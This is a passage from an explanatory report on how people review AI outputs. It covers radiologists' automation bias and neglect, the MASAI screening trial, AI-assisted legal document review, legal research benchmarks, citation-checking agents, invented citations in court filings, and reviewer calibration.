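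Without the marks, the three least experienced readers were certain that the falsely marked spots were clear in 19 of 30 readings. With the marks, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings either way. The group in between was slightly less certain with the marks, but the difference could be due to chance.

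The marks also helped the beginners. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that could be chance in so small a study. Many hospitals would accept that tradeoff, since a missed aneurysm can kill and a false alarm usually leads to another scan. The study may exaggerate the bias, because Kim and colleagues told readers to look at the AI's marks before forming their own view. Belief in the AI was also not the only reason for deference. Two of the radiologists said that the possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted.

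### Giving the system too little weight

The most detailed evidence of automation neglect comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the patient's clinical history, some with an AI system's estimated probability of disease and some with both. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so accuracy here means agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

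The AI, which saw only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of its estimates and the radiologists' own would have been more accurate than 86% of them. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own moved 18% closer to the AI's but on average became no more accurate. Clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4% closer to the experts'.

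Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure, but hurt the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a radiologist combines the two sources:

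log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own evidence).

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that the patient has the condition. An ideal reasoner sets both b and d to 1, and counts as "evidence from the AI" only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own evidence. Automation bias means that b is larger than d, and automation neglect means that b is smaller than d. The version that best fitted the data combined automation neglect with signal dependence neglect, a mistake of the same kind as correlation neglect. The radiologists double-counted evidence in the X-ray that both they and the AI had used.

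Radiologists can underweight an AI's estimate and still be misled by it when both rely on the same evidence. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the AI's estimate were entirely new information, it would quadruple the odds and bring the chance to 50%. But the estimate is based mostly on a shadow that the radiologist has already considered, so the odds should rise by only half, which brings the chance to 27%. A radiologist who overlooks this overlap and gives the AI half weight (b = 0.5) will double the odds and arrive at 33%, which is too high.

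Agarwal and colleagues prove that neglect alone does no damage in this model. A radiologist who merely underweights the AI adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision that changes is improved. The harm comes from double-counting, when radiologists treat evidence they have already seen in the image as new because the AI has also picked it up. Training radiologists to trust the AI more would increase the harm in cases where they already double-count.

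A later experiment suggests that the model Agarwal and colleagues used may be incomplete. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 members of the public to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, then showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise. People changed their judgments most when the verdict contradicted a belief they had held confidently, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. The Agarwal model predicts larger changes among people who are unsure, and two rival models fitted the data better. Lay people who see only a verdict may not behave like radiologists who see a probability. But the result offers another possible reason why the AI harmed confident radiologists, since contradiction may unsettle people who were sure and right.

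### Five years of use in a hospital system

Experiments last only a few sessions, but radiologists who use a system every day may learn how far to trust it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows a large American hospital system that began introducing AI in 2019 to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, before and after the introduction. When the AI found a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed a bright orange alert, and when it found none, it showed a grey marker.

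Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They disagreed with its negative findings only 2% to 3% of the time throughout. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that rejections may have fallen because radiologists learned from experience that the alerts were usually right, or because they stopped checking them. Rejection rates can't be used to tell which, because they measure how often radiologists agreed with the AI, not who was correct.

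The interpretation depends on how many alerts were false, which is unknown. If 15 of every 100 were false, the early radiologists, who rejected 30, must have dismissed at least 15 real clots, and the later ones, who rejected 12, must have accepted at least 3 false alerts. The hospital would then have moved from clear neglect of the AI's alerts to mild bias toward them, and its patients would probably be better off. If 30 of every 100 were false, the early radiologists might have been right every time, and the later ones would have accepted at least 18 false alerts.

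It is hard to tell from the outcomes whether the radiologists or the AI were right when they disagreed. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before they started using the AI and 10.3% afterwards, and death rates hardly changed. Some patients had a second scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected an alert. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. These scans are limited evidence about the original alerts because few patients had one, doctors had some reason to order them, and clots can form or dissolve between scans.

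Radiologists in the same hospital system also varied widely in how they treated the alerts. By the fifth year the median radiologist rejected almost none, while those near the sceptical end of the range rejected about half. Part of this spread is noise, because the quarter of radiologists who read the fewest scans had a median of only seven, which would contain about one alert. Even so, a hospital that reports an average rejection rate of 12% may employ some people who approve every alert and others who ignore the system.

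### Fracture detection with optional AI

Radiologists at a hospital in Budapest could choose whether to look at the output of a commercial AI fracture detector. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared that output with the radiologists' final reports, using a bone imaging specialist's judgment of which fractures were real as the reference standard. In February 2024, when the AI was available, there were 1,143 items to judge, of which 567 were fractures. The AI alone was right on 94.1% of the items and the radiologists on 93.4%.

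| February 2024 | Missed fractures | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 37 | 31 | 68 |
| Radiologists with optional AI | 57 | 19 | 76 |

The AI and the radiologists disagreed on 144 items, which is the sum of their errors, so the radiologists were right on every item the AI got wrong, and vice versa. The AI missed 37 fractures and raised 31 false alarms, often over harmless features such as small extra bones, while the radiologists missed 57 fractures and raised 19 false alarms.

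The final reports corrected all of the AI's errors but were still less accurate than the AI, because they also contradicted 76 of its 1,075 right answers, or 7.1%. By the break-even formula, a reader who corrects every error of a system this accurate can contradict at most 6.3% of its right answers without becoming less accurate than the system. The AI and the final reports never erred on the same case, so a perfect selector would have made no errors. The hospital gained nothing from this because nobody knew which of the two to believe.

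The kinds of error matter more than the small difference in accuracy. Compared with the AI alone, the radiologists' reports had 20 more missed fractures and 12 fewer false alarms. The reports were better only if a false alarm does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a missed fracture, and in an emergency department a missed fracture is usually worse. The difference in accuracy nearly disappears when results are counted by patient, with the radiologists and the AI both at 96.5%, because a patient with two fractures counts as correctly diagnosed if the radiologist finds one.

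The hospital did not record who opened the AI's output, so these figures do not prove that the radiologists rejected its advice. The AI may have marked some of the 57 missed fractures in output that nobody opened. The figures also do not show that having the AI made the radiologists worse. In November 2023, before they had it, they scored 92.4% and the AI, run afterwards on the same images, scored 90.7%. Their score then rose by one point, but the AI's rose by more than three and overtook it, perhaps because the February cases suited the AI better.

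### How the same readers can show both failures

Part of the conflict between bias and neglect comes from how researchers measure them. Suppose that a reader is right on 70% of some kind of scan and the system on 90%, that their errors are independent, and that nothing shows which answers are doubtful. The reader should then side with the system in every disagreement. They will catch none of its errors, which looks like extreme automation bias, but their accuracy will be 90%, the best they can achieve. Experiments with planted errors concentrate on cases where trusting the system leads to a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues looked at all cases and found that readers gave the AI too little weight overall. The same reader can therefore seem to trust the AI too much in one kind of study and too little in the other.

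Some of the harm is real bias, however, and it tends to fall on cases that the reader could have handled alone. In the aneurysm study, most of the readings that became more suspicious with AI were of arteries that the readers had confidently judged clear without it. Agarwal and colleagues found harm among radiologists who were confident that a condition was absent, and the Nottingham readers had been able to find most of the cancers that the AI missed. On difficult cases, where readers are unsure and the AI is often more accurate, they tend to give it too little weight.

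Experience protected readers from AI errors in the experiments, but it does not reliably do so in practice. Specialists resisted false alarms that misled trainees in the aneurysm study, and very experienced radiologists resisted wrong grades about twice as often as beginners in the mammography experiment. Yet Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no clear relation between years since medical school and agreement with the AI. The experiments compared people who could recognize the errors with people who mostly could not. Among qualified radiologists who read the same kind of scan every week, another ten years may add little to the ability to recognize errors. Agreement is also a poor measure of that ability, because a skilled reader should accept more correct alerts and reject more wrong ones.

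The way a system displays its answer affects how often physicians follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment that compared local explanations, which highlight part of the image, with global ones, which show similar past cases. With local explanations, physicians were right 92.8% of the time when the AI was right and 23.6% of the time when it was wrong. With global explanations, they were right 85.3% and 26.1% of the time. Highlighting made physicians more deferential, which raised their accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.5 when the AI was wrong. That trade improves overall accuracy for any system that is right more than a quarter of the time, so a display that increases automation bias can still be the better choice.

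Dratsch told RSNA that showing the probability of each output might reduce automation bias. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did see probabilities, and it was the uncertain ones that misled them. A hospital might do better to withhold uncertain estimates. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on mammography, recommends considering the harm from missed cancers when setting the AI's alarm threshold. With a lower threshold, the AI would miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms.

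### Deciding how many people read each scan

Agarwal and colleagues calculated what a hospital should do if radiologists keep combining evidence this badly. For most patients, the best choice was to let either the AI or the radiologist decide alone. Showing the radiologist the AI's estimate was rarely the best choice. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, argued for dividing the work this way in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," he said in a statement from RSNA (2025).

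The Swedish MASAI trial compared AI-supported mammography screening with standard Swedish screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the system estimated each woman's risk, used that estimate to send her scan to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to one of the two groups.

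| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarized in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Reading workload fell by 44%. Standard screening uses two readings per scan, so this implies that roughly nine scans in ten went to a single reader.

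Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are the best available check on what the programme misses, because they come to light whether or not anyone rereads the scan. The trial was designed to test whether AI would raise their rate by 20% or more, and it showed that AI did not. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because that interval includes 1, the result does not establish a reduction.

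The rise in sensitivity therefore came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Multiplying the rates by the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives about 75 more cancers found at screening in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced after the two-year window, and early treatment may have helped those women. Others might never have caused illness, in which case finding them did harm. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

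A programme can do well even if its readers misuse the AI's advice, because using the AI to choose how many people read each scan doesn't depend on how they respond to it. The system only has to rank scans well enough that few cancers end up in the low-risk group. Suppose it sends scans containing 90 of every 100 cancers to two readers, and a second reader raises sensitivity by ten percentage points. Having only one person read the other scans would then miss one more of those 100 cancers. Cancer would also be much more common in the scans that still get two readers, which should make those readers less prone to the misses that happen when targets are rare.

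The marks can also help on balance, even if automation bias is severe. Suppose the AI marks 90 of 100 cancers. If readers' sensitivity on the 10 unmarked cancers falls from 71% to 39%, as it did in the Nottingham study, they miss about three more cancers. They make up for this if the marks raise their sensitivity on the 90 marked cancers by four percentage points. If a weaker system leaves 27 cancers unmarked, readers miss almost nine more, and the marks have to raise sensitivity on the other 73 by about 12 points. Two programmes with the same reader bias could therefore get opposite net results from using AI.

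MASAI shows that one combination of AI and people did better than two people without AI. It does not show that the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone. It also cannot separate the effect of choosing the number of readers from the effect of the AI's marks. In most of the low-risk cases, no human checked the decision to do without a second reader. In a British screening study, people were in charge of a different step, arbitrating the AI's proposals to call women back for tests.

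*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Italy's national guideline now suggests using AI to decide whether one or two people read each mammogram. How well this works will depend on the AI system and the population screened. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of AI reading alone and found an average area under the curve of 0.89, but estimated that the value in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. At the lower end of that range, many more cancers would be assigned to a single reader, and the screening programme might not discover the problem until cancers appeared between screenings.

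## Lawyers reviewing documents, research and citations

Lawyers use AI to sort documents, research points of law, check bills and draft court filings. Nobody may ever learn that a search missed the document or precedent that would have decided a case, whereas a cancer that a radiologist misses usually comes to light later. Whether lawyers can find out what an AI system got wrong depends mostly on the task. They can read a random sample of the documents it rejected if it has sorted a fixed collection, but they have no comparable set of documents to sample if it has answered a question of law.

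### Document review

In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that the other side's requests cover, which lawyers call responsive documents. A collection can exceed a million documents, so software often ranks them and junior lawyers read the highest-ranked ones. Courts have accepted such software for more than a decade. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) explains that its reliability is measurable because the collection is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate.

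In 2026 the law firm Redgrave compared a generative AI tool, aiR for Review, with a conventional review of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on marketing drugs and handling controlled substances. In the conventional review, an older machine-learning tool ranked the documents and junior lawyers decided which were responsive. Keeling reports in *Results Are In* that the conventional review took a team of 24 people about 1,123 hours, while the AI review took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time.

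An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of results and judged 73 of them responsive. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports the recall and precision below, and the counts are calculated from them.

| Review of the 1,000 documents | Responsive documents found | Recall | Documents wrongly selected | Precision |
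|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI alone | 64 of 73 | 87.7% | 160 | 28.6% |
| Ranking software and junior lawyers | 47 of 73 | 64.4% | 73 | 39.2% |

The estimates are rough because the sample contained only 73 responsive documents. The 95% confidence interval for recall is 78% to 94% for the AI and 52% to 75% for the conventional review. The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

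The AI had better recall than the conventional review but lower accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. It classified 831 of the 1,000 documents correctly, compared with 901 for the conventional review. Someone who selected nothing would have got 927 right. The AI missed 17 fewer responsive documents than the conventional review but wrongly selected 87 more, so it did better only if missing a document does at least five times as much harm as selecting an unneeded one. Keeling thinks selecting more documents is worth it in many high-stakes cases. That is plausible when an unneeded document just takes a few minutes to read, but less so when handing it over would reveal a client's business secrets.

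### When junior lawyers have the final say

Cormack and Grossman object that Redgrave compared two different procedures. A junior lawyer had to approve each document the conventional review selected, but nobody had to approve the AI's selections. When Cormack and Grossman counted only the AI selections that the juniors had also judged responsive, the AI's recall fell from 87.7% to 59.5%, slightly below the conventional review's. This approval step can only remove documents, so it cannot raise recall. Here it removed about a third of the responsive documents the AI had found, though it presumably removed many irrelevant ones too.

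Before the junior lawyers reviewed its selections, the older software had reached 97.2% recall, against 88% for the generative tool. This comparison favors the older software because it had selected 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection. But the conventional review missed responsive documents mainly because the junior lawyers rejected them. The software had passed them about 71 of the 73 responsive documents, and they rejected about 24 of those.

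The conventional team's own quality check missed this problem. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the check sampled documents the team had set aside and put recall at 100%. When a junior wrongly rejected a document, the software was trained on that rejection, and the standard check could not detect the mistake. Cameron concludes that lawyers must test the people and the software together. The expert's random sample did this because it covered the whole collection, including documents that someone had already read and rejected.

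Even a proper sample can mislead lawyers if they look only at the discarded documents. Keeling reports that about 3% of the documents the conventional review discarded were responsive. But responsive documents made up only 7.3% of the sample, so the review had missed more than a third of them.

The 59.5% figure is a recalculation from old decisions, not a measurement of people reviewing the AI's work. The juniors never saw the AI's selections or its reasons, and they might have kept more of the responsive documents if they had. Redgrave did show its expert the AI's reasons for selecting 151 documents that the expert had rejected, and the expert changed 10 of them to responsive.

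Keeling presents the changes as documents that the AI helped the expert find. Cameron points out that no second expert judged whether the AI had corrected the first or merely persuaded him. Nobody showed the expert the AI's case against documents he had accepted, so the test also ran in only one direction. If all ten changes were right, the expert had originally missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. If some were wrong, the AI's explanations had led him to abandon correct judgements.

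### Disagreement about relevance

Cormack and Grossman argue that much of the apparent error in the Redgrave study is disagreement about which documents are relevant. They measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents both reviewers select divided by the number at least one selects. In the sample, the expert and the juniors both selected about 48 documents, and at least one selected about 149, for an overlap of 0.322.

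Low agreement between reviewers is normal for the profession. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies in which the overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.158 to 0.350. If two reviewers each select 100 documents, they have about 27 in common at an overlap of 0.158 and about 52 at 0.350. Even a single expert who judged the same documents again had an overlap of only 0.602 to 0.806 with his own earlier decisions.

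If reviewers differ this much, the AI's high recall may partly mean that the person who wrote its instructions understood the legal standard in the same way as the expert, which makes the result weaker evidence that the technology is superior. But the disagreement does not make the juniors' approval any more useful. A client who wants the expert's view of the case still loses a third of the relevant documents that the AI found, whether the juniors rejected them by mistake or because they held a different opinion. The reason for the rejections matters more when choosing a remedy, because more time would help careless juniors but not those who apply a different standard, who need clearer instructions.

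The juniors' decisions were more useful for training software than for overruling it. Cormack and Grossman trained a conventional machine-learning model on 2,000 of the juniors' decisions, none of them from the expert's sample. The model's selections overlapped more with the expert's (0.361) than the juniors' own selections did (0.322).

Averaging probably explains how a model can agree with the expert more than the juniors who trained it do. Suppose the juniors mark a certain kind of sales memo as responsive 80% of the time and miss it when they are tired. A model trained on 50 such memos, 40 of them marked responsive, may learn that the whole type is responsive and select all 50, including the ten the juniors missed. But if all the juniors wrongly believe that training slides are never responsive, the model will learn that mistake too, because nothing in the labels contradicts it.

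The difference between 0.361 and 0.322 is small for a sample with 73 responsive documents, and may not recur elsewhere. Redgrave studied one dispute, one team and one set of instructions to the AI, which it has kept confidential. Both sides also have an interest in the result. Keeling published his summary on the website of Relativity, the company that sells aiR, and Cormack and Grossman developed the training method that did well in their reanalysis.

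### Legal research

To test legal research, evaluators need questions with agreed answers. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), law firms supplied 200 questions about American law, with reference answers. Lawyers from a US firm answered the questions without using generative AI, and ChatGPT and three specialist legal products answered the same questions. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the anonymized answers. The AI tools averaged 80% for accuracy, and LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the lawyers scored 71%.

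Graders gave zero points to an answer that was missing or wrong in substance, and one to three points to an answer that was right in substance, depending on its flaws and omissions. These scores therefore do not mean that the lawyers got 29% of the questions wrong. A lawyer who earned two points on each of ten questions would score 67% without a wrong answer, while an AI tool with eight perfect answers and two wrong ones would score 80%.

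Vals AI notes that the lawyers received fewer scores of zero than the AI tools but more partial credit, because they wrote short answers that left out parts of the reference answer. Some of the AI tools' zeros were harmless because the tool crashed and returned nothing that could mislead anyone. An organization that put the 80% and 71% scores into the break-even formula would be treating incomplete answers as partly wrong, but the formula counts each answer as either right or wrong.

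Neither the lawyers nor the AI tools did better on every question. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organizations. The AI tools explained the general rule and its exceptions and scored 80% to 100%, while the lawyers largely left out the exceptions and scored 18%. Another asked about remedies in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers understood that the question was about securities and scored 100%. The AI tools scored between 3% and 80%, some because they thought it was about real estate, a mistake that a checker who knows the market would notice at once.

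The three largest legal research companies did not take part, and the tools date from July 2025. Today's tools are stronger, so the AI's lead has probably grown. But the comparison only measured how well lawyers answer questions themselves. Their value as reviewers depends on how many of the AI's wrong answers they would catch, which the comparison did not test.

### What experts prefer

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues (2026) studied whose answers experts prefer. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, 16 professors wrote and answered 40 questions that contract law students might ask, then compared answers without knowing who had written them. In nearly 3,000 comparisons, they preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time. They marked 3.5% of the AI's answers as harmful to students,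 against 12% of their colleagues' answers.

The researchers matched the AI's answers to the professors' in length and structure, so the professors were not simply rewarding longer answers. But an expert's preference does not prove an answer correct. Professors can mark an answer down only for errors they notice, so an answer with a mistake that sounds right to most contracts teachers may still win its comparison. The 3.5% figure has the same limit, since it counts only answers in which a professor saw some harm.

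Williams considers the study suited to its educational purpose but not to measuring reliability, because it did not score the answers against a known standard. Sarath Sanga, one of the study's co-authors, replies in effect that law often has no such standard, since two opposing arguments can both be good. In such cases, the judgement of other experts may be the best measure available, and the AI did very well by that measure. Expert judgement is a poor measure for questions that have a definite answer, such as whether a statute is still in force, because a whole panel could get the answer wrong.

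Invoice review has more definite answers, because the client's billing rules are written down. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with lawyers and billing specialists on 50 legal invoices, using the consensus of nine experienced reviewers as the reference standard. The best models correctly decided whether to approve or dispute an invoice 92% of the time, compared with 72% for experienced lawyers. The gap was wider for individual charges, where the best model had an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0 to 1) of 0.81 and experienced lawyers had 0.43.

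These researchers work for Onit, a company that sells legal software, and they refined the instructions for each model but gave the human reviewers one attempt. Members of the reference panel agreed only weakly about why a charge broke the rules, with a kappa of 0.331, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The human reviewers' average agreement with the panel rose from 72% to 78% when they said what they would dispute in practice instead of applying the rules strictly. In a real department, the reviewers would also know the history of the case, which the study withheld.

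Even so, a gap of 20 points makes it risky to let these lawyers overrule the system freely. It is better for an invoice reviewer to look up the rule the system cites and check whether the charge breaks it.

### Errors in the text and errors of omission

Williams divides the mistakes in AI-assisted legal drafting into errors of commission and errors of omission. Errors of commission appear in the text, such as an invented case, an altered quotation or a false account of what a court decided. An error of omission leaves out something the text needed, such as the controlling case in the AI-written memo described earlier. Williams argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work.

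One Vals question was which states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer listed Colorado, Maryland and New York, and noted that Colorado's programme was about to end. None of the specialist AI tools mentioned Colorado. If a tool names only Maryland and New York, a careful lawyer can confirm that it describes both statutes correctly and approve the answer. To discover Colorado, the lawyer would have to search the laws of the other 48 states.

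Omissions of this kind are a problem in court. Williams cites a New York judge who named "jurisdictional slippage" as a major fault of AI-generated filings, meaning that they ignore appeals court decisions that bind the judge. A citation check can miss this fault because the cases in the filing may all be real and the quotations exact.

Errors of commission also vary in how much work they take to find. A lawyer with a good database can quickly check whether a case exists. Finding an altered quotation requires the text of the decision, and finding a false account of the decision requires reading and understanding it. A reviewer who is short of time is therefore likely to check only whether the cases exist, even though a real case that doesn't support the argument can do as much damage as an invented one.

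In document review, reviewers can estimate how much the AI missed by redoing only a random part of the work, although Williams claims that they must redo the work to find omissions. Redgrave's expert found about 9 responsive documents among the 776 sampled documents that the AI had rejected, which gives an estimate for the whole collection. Williams holds that such statistics do not apply to generated documents because each one is unique. They cannot show that a particular memo is complete, but a firm that produces hundreds of memos could have someone research a random few afresh and estimate how often its tool misses important authority. The firm could then decide how concerned to be about omissions.

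### Software that checks citations

Software can take over some of the search for errors of commission. To test how well, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in some of the citations in excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022. They invented citations, swapped case names, changed page numbers, altered quotations and misstated what courts had decided. They also added false case summaries written by AI models. Of the 4,499 citations in the full collection, 1,107 were faulty.

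The AI agent that caught the most errors used the model GPT-5 and could search the web and a free legal database. It found 84% of the errors in the test portion; Liu and colleagues had reported 83% in an earlier version. But only 41% of its flags were right, so it flagged more correct passages than faulty ones. Claude Code, a commercial agent running the model Opus 4.8, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were right.

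On a typical draft, more of both agents' flags would be false alarms, because a smaller share of the citations would be faulty than in the test, where about a quarter were. Suppose a lawyer has 1,000 citations to check and 66 are wrong. If the agents treat right and wrong citations as they did in the test, the GPT-5 agent will catch about 56 of the errors and raise about 370 false alarms, while Claude Code will catch about 41 and raise about 60. Compared with Claude Code, the GPT-5 agent creates roughly 20 more needless lookups for each additional error it catches. Those lookups may be worthwhile for a brief to an appeals court, since a lawyer with a commercial database can settle most false alarms quickly and need not drop a correct citation because software flagged it.

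The failures had as much to do with access to information as with the models' abilities. The GPT-5 agent caught 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misstated decisions, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers, because the free database often lacks the official page numbers. The database also lacked 132 of the correct citations. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of these, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged 66%, apparently because it treated cases missing from the database as nonexistent.

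Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Liu and colleagues' fake citations referred to series of law reports that do not exist, while an AI model that invents a case often gives it a plausible reference to a real series. But the agent also found more than ten citation errors that the original human authors had made and nobody had corrected. The test did not measure omissions, because an agent that checks the citations in a brief does not look for missing ones.

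### Invented cases in court

Courts are receiving more filings with invented citations. Vals AI put the number of reported cases worldwide at over 370 in October 2025. In mid-2026, Williams cited a database with more than 2,293 incidents. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, report that both lawyers and people who represent themselves are submitting more of these filings.

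Many more people now use AI to write filings, so the count doesn't show that AI users have become more careless. In a study of 1,600 federal complaints that Williams cites, a detector flagged text as AI-written in about 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from 2026. Courts and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting invented cases.

Better models have not reliably solved the problem either. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with the earliest versions to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. *LegalCiteBench*, a test of 21 models, found that even the strongest had great difficulty reproducing exact citations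 from memory. A tool that looks up each case before citing it should do better, but someone still has to check its citations.

### Rules that require careful review

Courts have responded mainly by telling people to check what AI produces. New York's court system adopted an AI policy, Part 161, in March 2026, and it took effect on June 1. The policy allows AI use and offers a model rule that individual judges may adopt. According to Williams, the rule requires anyone who uses AI to understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations", "carefully review" the filing, and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases or statutes. By signing the filing, the user certifies that this review took place, and the court may impose sanctions if it did not. The rule covers both attorneys and people without a lawyer.

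The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. Lawyers may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the tool's results.

Williams, who works in New York's court system, argues that such rules require evidence that does not exist. To decide how much to check, a lawyer would need to know how often a particular tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Existing studies measure failure rates for a few tools at one point in time, and barely measure severity or the chance of detection. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks are not available.

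Williams finds that, in place of evidence, legal institutions prescribe procedures such as training, checklists, written policies and human review. Under official guidance, legal aid organizations should track their own error rates, but few have the staff or expertise to do so. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, a lawyer filed documents containing invented material even though the law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. Williams attributes this to the policy's failure to specify how much verification the tool and the task required.

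That explanation is not convincing for invented cases. A lawyer can look up every case in a brief without knowing the tool's error rate, and doing so meets the model rule's most specific demand, that filings contain no fabricated authorities. A lack of time or effort is more often the reason these cases go unchecked. Liu and colleagues list several lawyers who told courts they had not checked their citations because they were short of time.

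The criticism is much stronger for omissions and weak reasoning. "Careful review" of a finished text will not reveal a missing precedent, so a lawyer must decide how much fresh research to do, which depends on how often the tool misses things. A lawyer who signs the certificate after checking every citation may have complied with the rule in good faith without knowing whether the filing left out a binding decision. None of these studies measured how often practising lawyers catch wrong AI answers to legal questions, or how often they wrongly override correct ones. Without those two rates, nobody can calculate whether mandatory review makes legal research more accurate, though one can at least attempt that calculation for document review.

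New York's court system has also restricted which tools its staff may use. In its interim policy, it calls general-purpose AI unsuitable for legal research and writing because such tools may invent citations. The Vals results partly support this judgment. ChatGPT matched the specialist tools for accuracy but scored six points lower for the quality of its sources. That made the specialist tools more useful to a reviewer, who can use good citations to check an answer without starting from scratch.

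Checking citations also depends on access to the law. Liu and colleagues note that commercial databases in the United States can charge up to $100 per query, and that people without a lawyer often have no subscription. Canada has CanLII, a free database with judgments from all Canadian courts, and one Canadian tribunal observed that confirming whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Americans who represent themselves may have the same duty to check their citations as a large law firm but be unable to afford to do so.

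## Calibration of reviewers

Most reviewers look harder at the answers they feel unsure about, rather than rechecking or approving everything. This works only if they feel surer of right answers than of wrong ones, and if their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. A reviewer can meet either condition without meeting the other.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often someone is right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which people who report 70% confidence across a set of judgements are perfectly calibrated if about 70% of those judgements are correct. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

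Suppose a system gives 100 answers and 90 are right. Reviewer A reads them all and says each time, "I am 90% sure this is right." A is perfectly calibrated, but could have given these ratings without reading the answers. Because the ratings are all the same, they are useless for finding the ten errors.

Reviewer B is 97.5% sure of 80 answers, of which 78 are right, and 60% sure of the other 20, of which 12 are right. B is perfectly calibrated too, but 8 of the 10 errors are among the 20 answers that B doubts, so a colleague can find most of the errors by rechecking only that fifth of the answers. The area under the curve, which the PANORAMA study used to compare radiologists with AI, is 0.83 for B's ratings and 0.50, the level of chance, for A's.

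A reviewer who can tell which answers are less reliable can still do harm if poorly calibrated. Reviewer C doubts the same 20 answers as B but is only 40% sure that each is right. If the questions are yes-or-no, C will conclude that all 20 answers are probably wrong and reverse them, which corrects 8 and makes 12 correct answers wrong. B knows that the doubtful answers are right more often than not, and will either leave them alone or ask for another test.

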